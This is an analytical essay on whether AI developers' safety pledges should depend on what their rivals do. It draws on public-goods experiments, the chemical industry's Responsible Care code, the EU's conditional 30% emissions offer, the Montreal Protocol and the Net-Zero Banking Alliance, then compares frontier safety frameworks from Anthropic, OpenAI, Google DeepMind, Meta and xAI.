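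Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether peer pressure could help. Each of their 195 students first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. The students then pledged individual contributions and afterwards contributed in two stages. The targets and pledges were not binding, and everyone could see everyone else's choices. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another on the German school scale, where 1 is the best grade and 6 the worst. Depending on the version, they did this after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect payoffs.

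In all four versions, groups pledged less than their target and contributed less than they had pledged. Reviews raised targets and pledges more than contributions. The review at the end had the largest effect. Groups with that review contributed 19% more than groups with no review, and their average probability of catastrophe was 62% rather than 84%. Even that difference could be due to chance, since a difference at least as large would arise about one time in nine if the review had no effect.

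With one exception, players who pledged little gave little, but those who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes didn't. If developers behave similarly, a refusal to promise is more informative about a company than a generous promise. The graders seem to have understood this, since their grades in the review between the two stages depended on what a player had already given, not on the pledge.

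Small differences in the number of free riders were associated with large differences in group contributions. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage as a free rider. The 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips had 0.09 free riders on average, while the six that contributed 50 or fewer had 1.66. The free riders gave little, and conditional cooperators who saw this cut their contributions in the second stage. Communication may not persuade free riders to give more. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication improved results in another shared-loss game by helping cooperative players persevere, but it had no effect on genuine free riders.

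Review has more effect if players can reject the pledges they see. Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, paired 310 people and gave each 12 units. Each contributed unit returned 0.75 units to each member of the pair. In the simplest version with a review, contributions took effect only if both players approved the two pledges, and otherwise both kept their 12 units. Selfish players should pledge at most 2 units, but the average pledge was 7.6. Average contributions, counting rejected pledges as zero, were 5.5 units with the vote and 2.6 without it. They also showed no significant decline over 20 rounds, even though players changed partners every round.

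The vote protects generous players and gives stingy ones more to lose if the deal is rejected. If one player pledges all 12 units and the other pledges 6, the generous player gives up 1.5 units by rejecting the deal, while the other loses 7.5. A player can therefore pledge a lot without much risk. Most AI safety pledges lack the protection of binding approval, because a developer usually finds out how little its rivals are doing only after it has paid for its own safeguards.

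What each player would get without a deal also mattered. In two other versions, Lippert and Tremewan gave each player either 6 or 18 units if the pair failed to agree. Pairs approved more than 80% of deals when both players would get 6 and about 10% when both would get 18. Average contributions in these versions were 3.5 and 3.3 units. A developer that expects to do well without an agreement is likewise hard to reach one with, whatever it thinks of the danger.

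### Offers that depend on how many others join

Players can put the condition into the offer itself instead of pledging first and voting later. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) analyzes offers to contribute if at least *k* players, including the one making the offer, contribute. Each player chooses its own *k*, so thresholds can differ within a group.

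One developer's demand for wider participation can cancel other developers' less demanding offers. Suppose developers A and B will each adopt safeguards if at least three developers do, C and D will do so if at least four do, and E refuses. A, B, C and D can then all adopt them. But if D insists on five, E's refusal rules D out, and only A, B and C are left. C then drops out because it needs four adopters, which leaves too few for A and B, so nobody adopts.

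Players can choose offers that carry no risk of being exploited. Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if players do so and keep adjusting their offers when they can do better, every stable outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning no player could do better without another doing worse. This does not guarantee that everyone contributes. In the earlier example with five developers, the outcome in which four adopt safeguards and E refuses is also Pareto efficient, because E would lose a point by joining.

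*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) compares conditional offers with ordinary contributions in a repeated game in which players either contributed or did not. Conditional offers produced significantly higher contribution rates both when all players valued the public good equally and knew this, and when they valued it differently and did not know one another's values. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extends the idea to amounts, so that a player can offer *x* units if the group contributes *y* units in total. This would suit safety measures that can be adopted to different degrees.

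In the laboratory, the experimenter carries out participants' conditional offers automatically. AI developers would need someone to collect their offers, work out which can take effect together, and hold the companies to them. The developers would also need to agree on what counts as contributing, or a company could meet its rivals' conditions with weak safeguards.

### Groups that can refuse to start

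Stable-coalition theory predicts that a pledge will attract just enough members to make it worthwhile and that the rest will free ride. Kosfeld and colleagues tested this prediction with 164 people, some of whom played only the standard game. The others could form a group whose members had to contribute all 20 of their tokens, while outsiders could contribute any amount. In each round, players first said whether they wanted to join. Those who did then saw how many others had volunteered and voted on whether to form the group. A single no vote blocked it.

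With a return of 0.4 per token, three members are enough to make a group profitable. Each gets 23.3 tokens after paying a share of the group's running cost, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. The fourth player, who stays out, gets 44. When exactly three players volunteered, they formed the group only 23% of the time. When all four volunteered, they formed it 69% of the time, and 94% of the time in the last five rounds. Of the groups that formed, 83% included all four players.

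The main weakness of a high participation threshold is that a holdout can expect the others to go ahead without it. In these votes, the others often refused to. Players lost little by refusing in this version, since in rounds without a binding group they still gave 4.2 tokens on average and ended with about 22.5 each. But Kosfeld and colleagues also ran a version with a return of 0.65, where three members would have earned 38.3 each by going ahead, compared with an average of about 33.6 in rounds without a group. They still went ahead only 37% of the time. Many people will apparently give up money rather than let someone free-ride.

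Their stubbornness helped overall when the return was low, as the option to form a group raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 tokens. With the higher return, it raised them from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference that may be due to chance. Failed attempts to form a group may have lowered contributions in that version, because players contributed 8.5 tokens when no group formed, compared with 12.4 in the standard game.

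Detemple and Kosfeld (2023), in *Fairness and Inequality in Institution Formation*, repeated the experiment online with 308 people in groups of 4, 8 and 12. They adjusted the returns so that, at every group size, a binding group was profitable if at least half of the players joined. In the table, a group is nearly complete if at least three quarters of the players, but not all, have volunteered.

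| Players | How often a binding group formed | Share with a player who always rejected nearly complete groups | Average contribution out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 42% | 6.0 |
| 8 | 15% | 77% | 3.2 |
| 12 | 11% | 90% | 2.4 |

People did not become less tolerant of free riders as the number of players grew. About one in five always voted against nearly complete groups, whatever the size. But a larger group of voters is more likely to include such a person. If each volunteer has a one-in-five chance of refusing to tolerate a free rider, three volunteers will all vote yes about half the time, while seven will all vote yes only about a fifth of the time.

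Holdouts also responded less to rejection in the larger groups. After players rejected a nearly complete group, 45% of holdouts volunteered in the next round in games of four, but only 28% did in games of eight or twelve. In the published version, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) conclude that such groups "almost never form successfully" at these sizes. The September accord has six companies, a number between the sizes tested, so results from groups of four may make a unanimous pledge look easier than it would be.

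Conditional offers avoid some of this deadlock. Suppose seven of eight players volunteer, but one of the seven will contribute only if all eight do. If the vote must be unanimous, the agreement fails. If the other six have offered to contribute as long as six do, they can go ahead without the seventh. But, as with any lower threshold, the eighth player then has less reason to join.

Asking less of each member may not attract more members. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that few players join a coalition that requires members to do everything that would benefit the members as a whole, as theory predicts. But coalitions that demanded less did not attract more members, which counts against the theoretical case for a modest pledge.

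### From students to AI companies

The case for a common minimum doesn't depend on generosity, because even a company that cares only about profit can gain by raising the lowest proposal, as long as the pledge binds everyone who joins. Players who kept non-binding promises, by contrast, gave up money they could have taken without penalty. An executive may have the same scruples as a student in an experiment, but has to justify the expense of keeping a promise to a board and shareholders.

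It is harder to say whether companies would veto a partial pledge as often as students do. Shareholders might object to turning down a profitable deal just because a rival gets a better one. But companies have a commercial reason to veto that the students lacked. A developer that stays out of a pledge may take its members' customers, whereas a free rider in the laboratory takes nothing from contributors.

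Inequality usually makes cooperation harder. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) cite several experiments in which groups reached the efficient outcome less often when their members valued the public good differently. Lippert and Tremewan report that differences in wealth also typically reduce contributions, and that players may disagree about which rule is fair. A leading developer might think everyone should run the same tests, while a smaller one might think each should spend the same share of its revenue. A common minimum settles the form of the rule in advance, which may be why it did so well among unequal players, but companies would first have to accept that form.

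Repeated interaction does not guarantee cooperation, since contributions declined even in fixed groups. Cooperation can also drop at the end of a game. In Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment with a return of 0.4, average contributions in the version with binding groups reached 15.3 tokens in round 18 and then fell to 11 in the final round. The rivalry between AI developers has no scheduled last round, but a company that expects one developer to pull decisively ahead may behave as if the last round were near.

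None of these experiments reproduces the problem of scarce evaluators, where each developer's cost rises as more developers join. Kosfeld and colleagues split a fixed running cost among the members, so each paid less in a larger group. Detemple and Kosfeld charged every member the same fee. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a player's cost per chip rises once the cheap chips are gone but doesn't depend on how many others contribute. If a developer cuts back because audits have become more expensive, rivals that cooperate conditionally may mistake this for free riding and cut back as well.

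Players in these games could also see what their partners gave, in the same units as their own contributions. Barrett and Dannenberg note that countries stated their climate pledges in different terms, which made them hard to compare. Safety measures are also hard to compare, which gives a company more room to judge itself leniently. Even with complete information, the students who graded contributions at the end gave themselves an average grade of 2.4, more lenient than the 3.6 they received from their peers. A developer that decides for itself whether it has matched its rivals would probably be just as lenient, so a matching pledge needs someone else to make that judgment.

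## How conditional and partial pledges fared in other industries and treaties

Companies and governments have made pledges of these kinds with far more at stake than players in laboratory games. The US chemical industry adopted an unconditional code, and the European Union made a conditional offer to cut its emissions. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer combined a participation threshold with trade restrictions, and the Net-Zero Banking Alliance lost its largest members within a year. These four cases, chosen to illustrate four designs, show what went right or wrong in practice, but not how often each design succeeds.

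### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body for US chemical companies, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier. During the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls also found that people who lived away from chemical plants did not distinguish between companies, so a careless company's accidents also hurt careful ones.

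Every member of the association had to adopt the code, regardless of what companies outside it did. The code contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but a decade later it had never done so.

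*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' toxic emissions with non-members', using the reports that US law requires from manufacturing plants. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these firms belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

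The first members were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than comparable firms. Polluters have good reasons to join such a program, since they can learn from cleaner firms and cite their membership if sued. However, King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms later joined in large numbers or that clean ones left.

They then estimated how fast the two groups improved.

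| Estimate | Firms | Plants |
|---|---|---|
| Members' yearly improvement in their score, compared with non-members | −0.045 | −0.021 |
| The same, after removing each firm's or plant's fixed characteristics | −0.070 (not significant) | −0.009 (not significant) |
| Rise in non-members' yearly rate of emission cuts from 1990 | 10.8 points | 13.1 points |
| Rise in members' yearly rate of emission cuts from 1990 | 1.7 points | 5.7 points |

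Members improved more slowly than non-members, though the difference is small next to the score's typical variation of about 0.4 from firm to firm and year to year. The estimates in the second row are imprecise because they depend on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say the program made members worse, but are more confident that it didn't make them better. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

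The chemical industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but non-members of Responsible Care sped up their reductions more than members did. The industry total alone could therefore have made the program look like a success. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

King and Lenox thought Responsible Care needed informed outsiders who could impose penalties. In 2002, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security program required outside verification. Certification by outside auditors became mandatory for the whole program in 2005. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits the research with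 helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

Later evaluations give little support to that verdict. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents either. This may be because an auditor can confirm that a company has a management system even if its pollution hasn't fallen. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 plants now undergo outside audits and that members have cut several kinds of pollution since 2017. But these figures cover only members, so they have the same weakness as the industry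 total in the 1990s.

The US nuclear industry did better with a similar approach, according to research that King and Lenox cite. Its safety institute had fewer members, who competed less, and it had the backing of a government regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

King and Lenox did not measure what the code cost each company. The code probably became slightly cheaper to follow as more companies joined, because members taught one another at workshops and large firms had a reason to help small ones. Companies could also move at their own pace, which kept the cost down but weakened the code. An AI safety framework that lets the developer set its own thresholds and grade its own progress has much the same structure. The main difference is that US law required chemical plants to report their emissions whether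 or not their owners had joined, and outsiders used those reports to discover that membership made no difference. AI developers have no equally simple measure of harm to report.

### The European Union's offer of 30%

In March 2007, the EU's heads of government made a "firm independent commitment" to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 20% from 1990 levels by 2020 (Council of the European Union, *Presidency Conclusions*, 2007). They also pledged a 30% cut if other developed countries committed themselves to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately according to their responsibilities and respective capabilities".

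The text did not define "comparable" or "adequately", and it named no one to judge whether others had met the condition. Skovgaard (2013), in *The Limits of Entrapment*, interviewed officials involved in the negotiations and found that the governments had left the wording open. The governments also had only two months to study the costs between the European Commission's proposal and the final decision. Some officials at the Commission, the EU's executive, had worried that a split target would leave the EU stuck at 20% forever.

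Before the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009, EU member states agreed that other countries' offers did not meet the condition for raising the EU's emissions-reduction target from 20% to 30%, but they disagreed about whether to raise it anyway. Britain wanted to do so before the summit, but most governments preferred to hold the offer back to put pressure on others. At the summit, the leaders of Britain, France and Spain favored 30%, Germany's Angela Merkel wanted the United States to offer more first, and the Polish and Swedish prime ministers were opposed. In May 2010, the European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* concluded that the conditions were "clearly not met".

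By then, moving to a 30% cut had become cheaper. In 2008, the Commission had estimated that the 20% cut would cost at least €70 billion in 2020. After the recession, it lowered that estimate to €48 billion and put the cost of a 30% cut at €81 billion. The larger cut was therefore expected to cost €11 billion more than the EU had been willing to pay for the smaller one. Supporters of the 30% cut began to argue that it would benefit Europe whatever other countries did. But the recession had also left companies with less money to invest, and Skovgaard found that finance and industry ministries had become much more involved than in 2007.

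The EU never moved to 30%, and its joint commitment for 2013 to 2020 remained 20%, according to a review by the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate body. In June 2014, the EU repeated the 30% offer at climate talks in Bonn. *Concerns over no 'revisit' of mitigation ambition by developed countries*, by Chiew and Bose, reports that developing countries at the talks complained about the conditions. Liberia's representative asked developed countries to drop them, arguing that an act of good faith would encourage everyone to do more.

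The EU kept the unconditional part of its pledge, which it wrote into law. The European Environment Agency reports that emissions were 26% below 1990 levels in 2019 and 34% below in 2020, when the pandemic reduced them further. The Commission had expected a 30% target to require a cut of only 25% within Europe, with foreign credits and unused emission allowances covering the rest. So the EU made the domestic cut that a 30% target would have required, without committing to it. Recession and changes in industry account for some of that cut, and the EU didn't buy the additional reductions abroad that a 30% target would have allowed it to count.

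The conditional part seems to have given other countries very little incentive to act. Skovgaard reports that no other government at Copenhagen asked the EU to move to 30%. The extra cut may have been too small. By a rough calculation, the additional ten percentage points came to about 565 million tonnes a year, or around 1.5% of world emissions if the EU's share was 13%, as opponents of the move argued at the time. Few countries would restructure their energy supply for that. In a group of six AI companies, one company's safeguards could matter much more to the others.

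Each country's costs probably fell as others joined. The Commission expected the 30% target to reduce the output of most energy-intensive industries by about one additional percent if other countries met only their minimum pledges, and by less if they did more, because fewer competitors would have looser rules. A pledge that takes effect after others join makes sense when costs fall this way, but this one failed because the governments that would have to pay for the larger cut also decided whether they had to make it.

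AI developers would find it even harder to define what counts as comparable. Countries measure emissions in tonnes, yet they disagreed about how to allow for differences in wealth and for the collapse of Eastern Europe's heavy industry after 1990. Because the EU's default was the weaker target, vague wording in its condition favored doing less. A developer with an escape clause starts from the stronger safeguards, so vague wording favors keeping them, provided that someone other than the developer decides whether the condition holds.

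### The Montreal Protocol: a threshold and a trade ban

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators, aerosols and electronics factories. Every country has now ratified it, a result the standard coalition model can't explain.

Under Article 16 of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty would take effect once at least eleven countries had ratified it and those countries accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. Article 4 required members to stop importing those chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Restrictions on exports and on products containing the chemicals came later. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

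The threshold can explain only why the early members joined. It assured them that they would not act alone, and because it counted consumption as well as countries, eleven small countries could not start the treaty by themselves. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989 with about 30 members. Well over 100 more countries joined after that, when the threshold no longer gave them a reason to.

The Montreal Protocol's trade measures applied to non-members, which risked losing their suppliers and export markets. The effect of these measures is hard to isolate because in 1990 the members also created a fund to pay for developing countries' costs of compliance. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and both had asked for such help. Members rarely had to restrict trade, which is consistent with either the threat working or countries joining for the money.

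Low costs explain why the largest consumers were willing to start. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long run. It estimated the benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at about $3.6 trillion if other countries also complied and about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. The United States therefore did not need a conditional pledge. It had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, long before the treaty. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. As substitutes improved, members replaced the original goal of halving consumption with a complete phase-out.

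However, cheap substitutes don't remove the incentive to free ride. A country that gave ozone loss a low priority could still save money by continuing to use CFCs while others switched. The trade measures and the fund addressed that problem.

The six-firm example shows how a threshold and a trade measure can work together. Each adopter gives every firm 2 points and loses 5 itself, and only three firms adopt. If every member refuses to deal with outsiders, each outsider loses 0.7 points per member, and the members lose nothing.

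| Firms already in | Next firm gets if it stays out | Next firm gets if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9 | 3 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 5 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 7 |

The refusal to deal would not persuade a fourth or fifth firm to join, but it would persuade a sixth and keep all six from leaving. Without a threshold, the group would remain at three. A threshold of five gets the group past the fourth and fifth firms, and the sixth then joins. Once all six are in, the pledge no longer depends on a threat to abandon the safeguards, which rivals might not believe.

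The cost of complying with the Montreal Protocol appears to have fallen as more countries joined. More members meant a larger market for substitutes, more reason to improve them and fewer places to sell products made with CFCs. Some AI safety tools might also get cheaper as more developers join a pledge, but a shortage of evaluators would raise costs, and developers have no cheap substitute for releasing a more capable model sooner.

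AI developers also lack a simple way to exclude outsiders. They could withhold shared safety tools or threat information, but that might make the outsiders more dangerous. Cloud companies and chipmakers could refuse to supply a developer that has not joined, but companies that jointly refuse to deal with a competitor risk an antitrust case. Governments could impose such restrictions legally, as they did under the Montreal Protocol. It also helped the protocol that only a few companies made CFCs, in quantities that inspectors could count.

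### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance: a pledge that lost its members

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative. Its members promised to bring the emissions linked to their loans and investments to net zero by 2050. They also promised to align their financing with a 1.5°C limit on global warming (Washington Examiner, *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*). At its peak, the alliance had nearly 150 banks with more than 40% of the world's banking assets (Mexico Business News, *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down*, 2025).

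The departures began after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024 (AFP, *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025). Goldman Sachs left in early December, and the rest of the six largest US banks had followed by 7 January. Canada's largest banks left later that month, and several Japanese banks left in March.

The alliance then relaxed its terms. Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) notes that the alliance's April 2025 guidance gave banks more flexibility, and members no longer had to align their targets with 1.5°C. HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. Easier terms may have kept some smaller banks in, but they didn't stop the departures. This fits the laboratory result that less demanding coalitions attract no more members, and suggests the size of the commitment was not the main reason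 banks were leaving.

On 27 August, the alliance's steering group asked members to vote on replacing membership with a set of guidelines. UNEP FI (2025), the alliance's host, said this model would continue to support banks worldwide. The members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October. Banks can still use its guidance on setting targets, but they no longer have a joint commitment. A similar group for asset managers had suspended its work in January, shortly after BlackRock left, according to ESG Dive (2025).

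Insurance Journal (2025) reports that some US lawmakers had alleged that membership breached antitrust rules. Even without a court ruling, such an allegation can be enough to make a bank leave, because defending a lawsuit is expensive and the bank can keep its own climate target after leaving. The banks most exposed to US politicians left first, which also suggests political pressure. But the same election improved the prospects for oil and gas lending, so some banks may have left mainly to do more of that lending. The banks' public statements can't settle which motive mattered more, because a bank has little reason to admit to either.

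Antitrust risk can rise as a pledge gains members. An agreement among banks with 40% of the world's banking assets looks more like a restraint on competition than one among banks with 2%. Political exposure can instead rise as members leave, because each remaining member becomes easier to single out. Banks kept leaving the alliance after its largest US banks had gone, which suggests that losing fellow members mattered more to the later leavers than any reduction in antitrust risk.

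If members protect one another in this way, pressure on some of them can make the whole pledge collapse. In the earlier example with falling costs, six firms each gain 5 points from adopting safeguards, and each firm's cost is 8.5 points minus the number of adopters, or 2.5 when all six adopt. Suppose a hostile government adds 3 points to the cost of two firms. Both leave, but the other four stay because their cost rises only to 4.5. If the government puts the same pressure on three firms, the cost for the other three rises to 5.5, so they leave too, even though the government put no pressure on them.

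AI developers are more exposed to this danger than the banks were in one respect. Most leading Western developers are American, so a single government could pressure nearly all of them at once, whereas the banks came from dozens of countries. The White House hosts the September accord, however, which gives its six signatories political cover that the banks lacked, for as long as the administration supports it. A bank could also leave the alliance without directly making the others' climate commitments more expensive to keep, but a developer that drops its safeguards may release a model sooner and take customers from those that keep theirs. One departure could therefore set off the next even without political pressure.

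## Whether a developer's pledge should track what its rivals do

A developer that cannot stop its rivals from leaving or ignoring a joint pledge can still decide how much their conduct affects its own safety framework. Anthropic has taken three different approaches to this since September 2023, when it published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. By March 2026, eleven other companies had frameworks. Williams and Freund, who assessed the policy for the research institute GovAI, say that many of these companies used Anthropic's as a model.

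### From an emergency exception to a lower default

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. If a model was about to reach a level before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

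The 2023 version of Anthropic's pledge had one narrow exception. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. A competitor that was merely less careful would not have met this test.

In October 2024, the second version extended the exception to ordinary competition. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would then press the US government to regulate the danger. Anthropic put this clause in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to pause as binding. Williams and Freund think the company failed to correct those readers.

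Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the promise to pause and split the safeguards into two lists. One contains what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do. For example, it will keep its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons, including filters, access controls and security against theft. The other contains measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risks low, and that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

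Anthropic's own commitments differ most from its recommendations for the industry when it comes to the most advanced models. Once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic promises ambitious security projects, detailed logs of its own AI development, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and reports reviewed by at least one independent expert. It recommends that the industry go much further, with each developer making a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor a malicious insider, even the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe.

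Williams and Freund describe the move from the second version of Anthropic's pledge to version 3.0 as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals have strong ones or if it has a clear lead.

| What Anthropic knows | Safeguards under the second version | Safeguards under version 3.0 |
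|---|---|---|
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Strong | Strong |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Strong, but Anthropic may go lower | Weaker, but Anthropic may go higher |
| Anthropic can't tell what close rivals have | Strong | Weaker, but Anthropic may go higher |
| No rival is close | Strong | Strong, while the lead lasts |

A company that knew everything about its rivals could reach much the same level of safety from either starting point. But developers rarely see one another's safeguards in detail, so the usual case is probably the third row, where the starting point decides the outcome. Anthropic needed evidence about a rival before it could do less under the second version, but it now needs evidence about its rivals before it has to do more.

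### What would make Anthropic do more

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, contains two promises of delay that depend on its competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
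- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection and delay until it can.

Its promise to match a rival's better safeguard at comparable cost applies more widely, but does not necessarily require any delay.

These conditions leave a large gap between them. Suppose four competitors are close to building a highly capable model, three with strong safeguards and one with weak ones. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not all of its competitors are careful, so neither promise to delay applies, even though only one competitor is careless. If Anthropic had promised to match the median competitor, it would still have to delay.

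Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold and will have to use its judgment. The European Union's conditional offer to cut emissions by 30% had a similar weakness, because the EU's governments judged for themselves whether its conditions were met. Anthropic's conditions are more specific than the EU's were.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February without restoring the old default. In April it made clear that it might pause in situations the competitor promises don't cover. It later empowered its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The July revision, version 3.4, was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

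That revision also changed the threshold for automated research, and so changed which models the promises of delay apply to. Anthropic now says the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet it. Whether Anthropic now has to delay anything therefore depends on how soon it expects a model that meets the threshold, and on what it can find out about its competitors.

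### How other developers account for rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 clause resembles Anthropic's second version, since both start from strong safeguards. But OpenAI can use its clause only after a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, whereas Anthropic could have used its clause when a rival was merely about to cross a threshold. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival also limits how far it can lower its safeguards.

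Google DeepMind adopted part of the structure of version 3.0 a year before Anthropic did. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 recommended certain safeguards for the whole industry, because they would benefit society much less unless other developers adopted them too. It added that Google DeepMind's own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

If Google DeepMind and Anthropic each wait for evidence that the other has adopted a safety measure, neither has to adopt it. Their policies would permit both to keep weak safeguards, even if each would be willing to adopt stronger ones alongside the other. Pledges to match a rival's safeguards have the same problem.

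Meta's definition of danger in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 depends partly on what rivals have released. Under the framework, Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on its list if it couldn't reduce the risk. A model doesn't meet that test if it gives an attacker only what other tools already provide. A rival's release of a dangerous model can therefore make Meta's next one more acceptable under the framework, without Meta having to invoke an escape clause.

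xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set fixed test scores in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. One of its conditions for deployment was that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. Rivals' conduct doesn't affect such a standard. However, a model can pass the test and still be dangerous if the requests it answers are the harmful ones or the test misses how attackers behave.

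These escape clauses matter little when a developer's framework rarely requires anything as demanding as a pause. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and almost none of the frameworks specified a level of capability at which the company would pause development.

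Under the same scoring, a company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 52%. Matching the best rival on every point would therefore be a large improvement for every company, but would still leave it at about half of the standard.

### Falling behind, or sinking together

Anthropic's main argument for tracking rivals is that if a careful company stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, adds that some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. They resemble a firm in the two-firm pacing example that thinks the hazard is too low to justify slowing down.

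How much a lone pause achieves depends on the kind of danger. It achieves nothing in the pacing example, but it reduces the risk in Gan's model, where every lab's research adds danger. Anthropic's argument also assumes that AI is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which the company has a financial interest in believing.

Critics of pledges that track rivals' behavior worry that the least careful developer will set the level for everyone. Suppose three developers would each keep their safeguards at 100 in a careful industry but promise only 60 unconditionally, and a fourth stays at 20. If the three do only what they promised, each drops to 60. The fourth developer's safeguards are 80 points short of 100, and the other three lose a combined 120 points because of it.

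Anthropic's unconditional promises limit this decline, and its chief executive thinks a careful company can also lead others to improve. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

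This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible. It also requires one company to act first. Anthropic can't attract recruits with a practice it adopts only after its rivals do, so Amodei's argument supports a longer list of unconditional promises. Williams and Freund suggest some inexpensive ones, such as minimum spending or staffing for safety goals, and board approval before the company deploys models above a certain capability.

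Amodei admits that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, and that staying ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers this a bad trade-off. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race on capabilities as well as one on safety, and that the safety standard it is pulling them towards is still far too low. The trade-off looks better if one thinks, as Amodei does, that careful work can make the risks very small.

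The danger of falling behind explains why a company would want a way out of its promises. The second version of Anthropic's pledge already had one, which would have let the company keep going if a careless rival caught up, so Anthropic needed another reason to change the default.

### Promises a company does not expect to keep

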